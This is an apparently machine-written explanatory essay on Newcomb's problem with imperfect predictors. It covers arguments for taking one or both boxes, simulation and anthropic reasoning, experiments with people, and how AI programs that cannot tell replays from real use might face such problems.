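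Someone who knows her group and these rules is in the philosophy student's position. She knows that the opaque box is full if she is in the small group and probably empty if she is in the large one, and either way she should take the extra $1,000. But if the groups depend on something she can't observe, such as brain volume or a gene variant, her choice is evidence about her group. Taking one box raises her estimate that the opaque box is full to 77%, and taking both lowers it to 23%.

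A participant also knows many things about herself that the predictor ignores. Neal considers a 70% accurate predictor and a participant who belongs to an unusual fifth of the population in some respect that the predictor doesn't measure. On his assumptions, her confidence in the forecast should fall to about 56%. This violates his condition, but it is still well above 50.05%, the level above which the two theories recommend different choices. His condition is therefore stricter than it needs to be for the theories to conflict.

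Nobody is likely to set up this game. To learn how many people in each group take one box, the predictor would have to convince a sample of them that the game was real and that its predictions were accurate, before they were accurate. It would then have to repeat the deception with other claimed accuracies until the claimed accuracy matched the results. Neal thinks the two would very likely match at a useful level, but he can't prove it.

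### The case for taking both boxes

Neal argues that a target facing this predictor should take both boxes, and he approaches the conclusion through simpler cases:

- **A gene that affects the decision rule.** Suppose everybody wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, and the gene works by inclining people towards a way of reasoning that recommends smoking. Fred then has no tickle to notice, and evidential decision theory seems to tell him to stop. Neal thinks he should still smoke, because the gene is there or not whatever he does.
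- **An impersonal Newcomb problem.** The predictor fills everyone's box if most of the population would take one box, and nobody's otherwise. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. Someone who finds both equally likely and thinks herself typical should be 80% sure, after taking one box, that one-boxers are the majority. The evidential calculation therefore favours one box. But everyone's box has the same contents, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.
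- **Newcomb's problem with groups.** The forecast matches the choice because both have common causes, such as upbringing, religion or the books people have read. If the target knew exactly which causes were at work, it would take both boxes. Neal concludes that it should do the same without knowing.

The best-known argument against Neal is the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?", since most one-boxers leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers with a thousand. Neal compares this to a non-smoker asking Fred why he is dying if he is so clever. Fred can answer that he has the gene through no fault of his own. The taunt fails completely in the impersonal problem, where nobody gets the million unless everybody does. But in the standard problem, people who reason differently do find different amounts in the boxes, so Neal has to treat a target's way of reasoning as luck, like having a gene.

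Some philosophers reject his second kind of gene. Ellery Eells held that a common cause can affect a rational person's beliefs and desires but not the rule by which she decides. Neal answers that careful people have disagreed about decision rules for decades, so some of them must be making a mistake. Horgan accepted that a gene could, however implausibly, affect the choice itself, and thought that Fred should stop smoking in that case. So the two sides agree about what each theory advises but disagree about which advice is rational.

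Evidential theorists most directly contest the last step of Neal's argument, from known causes to unknown ones. The philosopher John Pollock imagined a gene that settles both the choice and the forecast, and a test for it that costs $500. The target would take both boxes whatever the test showed, so Pollock thought it should skip the test and take both boxes without it. Ahmed replies that the target's choice is a sign of what is in the box if it chooses before the test, but not if it chooses afterwards, so different choices can be rational at the two times.

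Neal finds the consequence of this reply absurd. In the smoking case without a tickle, evidential decision theory would have Fred pay to find out whether he has the gene and then smoke whatever the answer, when he could have had the same pleasure without paying.

In a related argument, a friend who wishes the target well can see into the opaque box, and she would always advise taking both boxes. Cavalcanti answers that her advice gives the target no information, because it would be the same whatever the box contains. This is right, but a defender of causal decision theory doesn't need the advice to be informative, because the target already knows that someone better informed would want it to take both boxes.

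### When the target may be the simulation

Neal gives the opposite advice about a predictor that is almost always right. His argument has four premises:

1. Near-perfect accuracy about people requires a detailed simulation of their thoughts, since a stray memory or a broken pencil can change a choice.
2. A detailed enough simulation of a person is itself conscious, and it can't tell that it is a simulation.
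3. The target should therefore give equal probability to being the real person and being the simulated one.
4. The simulated person cares about what the real one receives.

If the target is the real person, taking one box costs $1,000. If it is the simulated person, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With a probability of 0.5 for each case, the expected gain from taking one box is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so causal decision theory recommends one box. Evidential decision theory also recommends one box, so the two theories no longer conflict.

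Causal decision theory can recommend one-boxing even if the probabilities are unequal. It does so whenever the chance of being the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001, so a target would have to be about 99.9% sure that it was the real one before the theory recommended taking both boxes.

Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. The target then does best by taking one box with a probability of about 0.9998, which earns it eight cents more on average than always taking one box.

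The first premise is plausible for people but doesn't hold for every target. Drescher's predictor makes no copy that its target might be, so causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes. The second premise assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Neal says that if a simulation had no experiences, he would treat its forecast like one based on groups and take both boxes.

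Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* how far this reasoning extends to less accurate predictors. They model a 75% accurate predictor as one that tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails, it simulates the target and fills the box according to the simulation's choice. The target has to estimate how likely it is to be the simulation, and philosophers disagree about how to do this. The same dispute arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person doesn't know how many times she has been woken.

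| Method | Reasoning | Chance of being the simulation | Causal gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | The target faces the choice whichever way the coin lands, so heads stays at 1/2 | 1/4 | $249,250 |
| Thirding | Tails leads to two choices and heads to one, so heads falls to 1/3 | 1/3 | $332,667 |

Causal decision theory recommends one box either way. Cooper and colleagues prove that, when combined with a version of thirding, causal decision theory can approve the policy that the target, reasoning evidentially, would have wanted to commit to in advance, in a wide range of such problems. Their methods require the predictor's response to vary continuously with the target's probability of choosing each option. A predictor that fills the box whenever one-boxing is more likely than not does not meet this requirement, because its response jumps when the probability of one-boxing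 passes one half.

They suggest that a target might reason this way even if nobody literally simulates it, and here they disagree with Neal. His survey-based predictor, with 77% accuracy, is right as often as one that simulates its targets 54% of the time and guesses at random the rest of the time. If equal accuracy is enough, causal decision theory should also recommend taking one box when the predictor uses a survey. But a survey contains nothing that deliberates about boxes, so it is hard to see how the target could suspect that it was inside one.

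### What each advantage implies for the choice

The predictor's advantages link its forecast to the agent's choice in different ways, and the advice to the agent depends on the link. The table assumes the usual stakes and a skilled predictor.

| Link | Advantage behind it | Evidential advice | Causal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the target chooses first | Time or computing power | One box, unless the target learns what the copy did | One box if the target may be the copy, otherwise both |
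| Something inside the target shapes both the forecast and the choice | A view of internal states | One box, unless the target can sense what the predictor measured | Both boxes |
| Earlier choices reveal a habit | Records | One box, unless the target knows its record and the predictor's rule | Both boxes, unless this choice affects later rounds |
| The predictor's handling produces the choice | Control of inputs | One box, unless the target sees through the method | Both boxes |

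Acting first does not by itself link the predictor's prediction to the target's choice. But it does fix the contents of the box before the target chooses, so causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in most rows of the table.

A person who remembers taking one box nine times, and knows that the predictor goes by the majority, can infer that the opaque box is full. A prediction based on past choices therefore makes a poor Newcomb problem for people with good memories. It works better with a language model, which doesn't remember its earlier tests.

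### How people respond to imperfect predictors

Two experiments have had people play versions of Newcomb's problem for small sums. Neal describes one by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992). After several dozen questions about other games, 40 participants read that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their next choice. One box held 20 points and the other held 250 or nothing. According to the instructions, 92% of earlier one-boxers had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of two-boxers. On these figures, taking one box yields 230 points on average and taking both yields 62.5. Of the participants, 65% took one box.

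The program did not exist. But Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the participants' earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures probably overstate how well the rule would predict new people, because Shafir and Tversky chose it to fit the same 40 participants. Neal adds that the stakes were only about a dollar and that the participants had little time to think.

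The second experiment included no claim about accuracy. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four online studies with 1,305 people. One box held $1, and the second held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only that box. In a comparison condition, a random device determined whether the second box held the $3.

| Study | Who or what filled the box | Took one box |
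|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI system | 41.0% |
| 1 | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| 2 | AI system, no conversation | 45.0% |
| 2 | AI system, after a short conversation | 42.0% |
| 2 | Random device, in both versions | 15.3% |

Across both studies, mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39. A participant who takes only one box earns $1 less whatever the prediction, getting $3 instead of $4 if that box is full and nothing instead of $1 if it is empty. About 43% of people one-boxed, so average earnings were between 10.7% (if every box was full) and 42.9% (if every box was empty) lower than if everyone had taken both.

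In a third study, which used imagined situations such as a job interview, 26.7% chose the equivalent of one box when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when no one had made a prediction. People seem to attribute predictive power to human experts at least as readily as to AI.

Naito and Shirado conclude that the prediction moved people towards evidential reasoning, but their figures make this doubtful. With a certain $1 and a possible $3, evidential decision theory favours taking one box only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62%, which makes one box worth an expected $1.86 and both worth $2.14. One-boxers and two-boxers also gave similar estimates. Some participants may have believed the accuracy was higher, but others probably didn't do the calculation, and up to a quarter gave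 up the dollar even when a random device had filled the box.

The AI in these studies did not actually predict people's choices. In the fourth study, it forecast one-boxing in all five rounds for some people and two-boxing in all five for others, and revealed its forecast after each round. Its accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, mainly because people whose box was always empty learned to take the dollar. But 30.6% of that group still took one box in the last round, twice the share that did so with a random device in the second study. To get its targets to one-box, a predictor may therefore need a reputation for accuracy more than a method of prediction, at least when the targets are people playing for a few dollars.

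### Targets that run on computers

AI agents are likely to meet such problems more often than people do, because programs are much easier to copy. Cavalcanti argued this in 2009 without counting real cases, and imagined a company choosing a decision theory for its programs. If the programs could observe that forecasts of their choices were usually right, the company would prefer evidential decision theory, since one-boxers would earn more. Developers already replay conversations with copies of their models and act on the results, but a replay becomes a Newcomb problem only if the model has a goal that depends on the forecast and a reason to defy it.

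The company might also find that the choice of decision theory matters less than it expected, because a program that can't tell a replay from real use has a causal reason to take one box, as Neal's simulated person does. The theories would recommend different choices if the program could recognise real use with near certainty, or if the predictor worked from a probe or a record instead of a replay. Neal declines to say what an AI should do, noting that it isn't clear whether a program and its exact duplicate, running on two computers with identical inputs, are two conscious beings or one.
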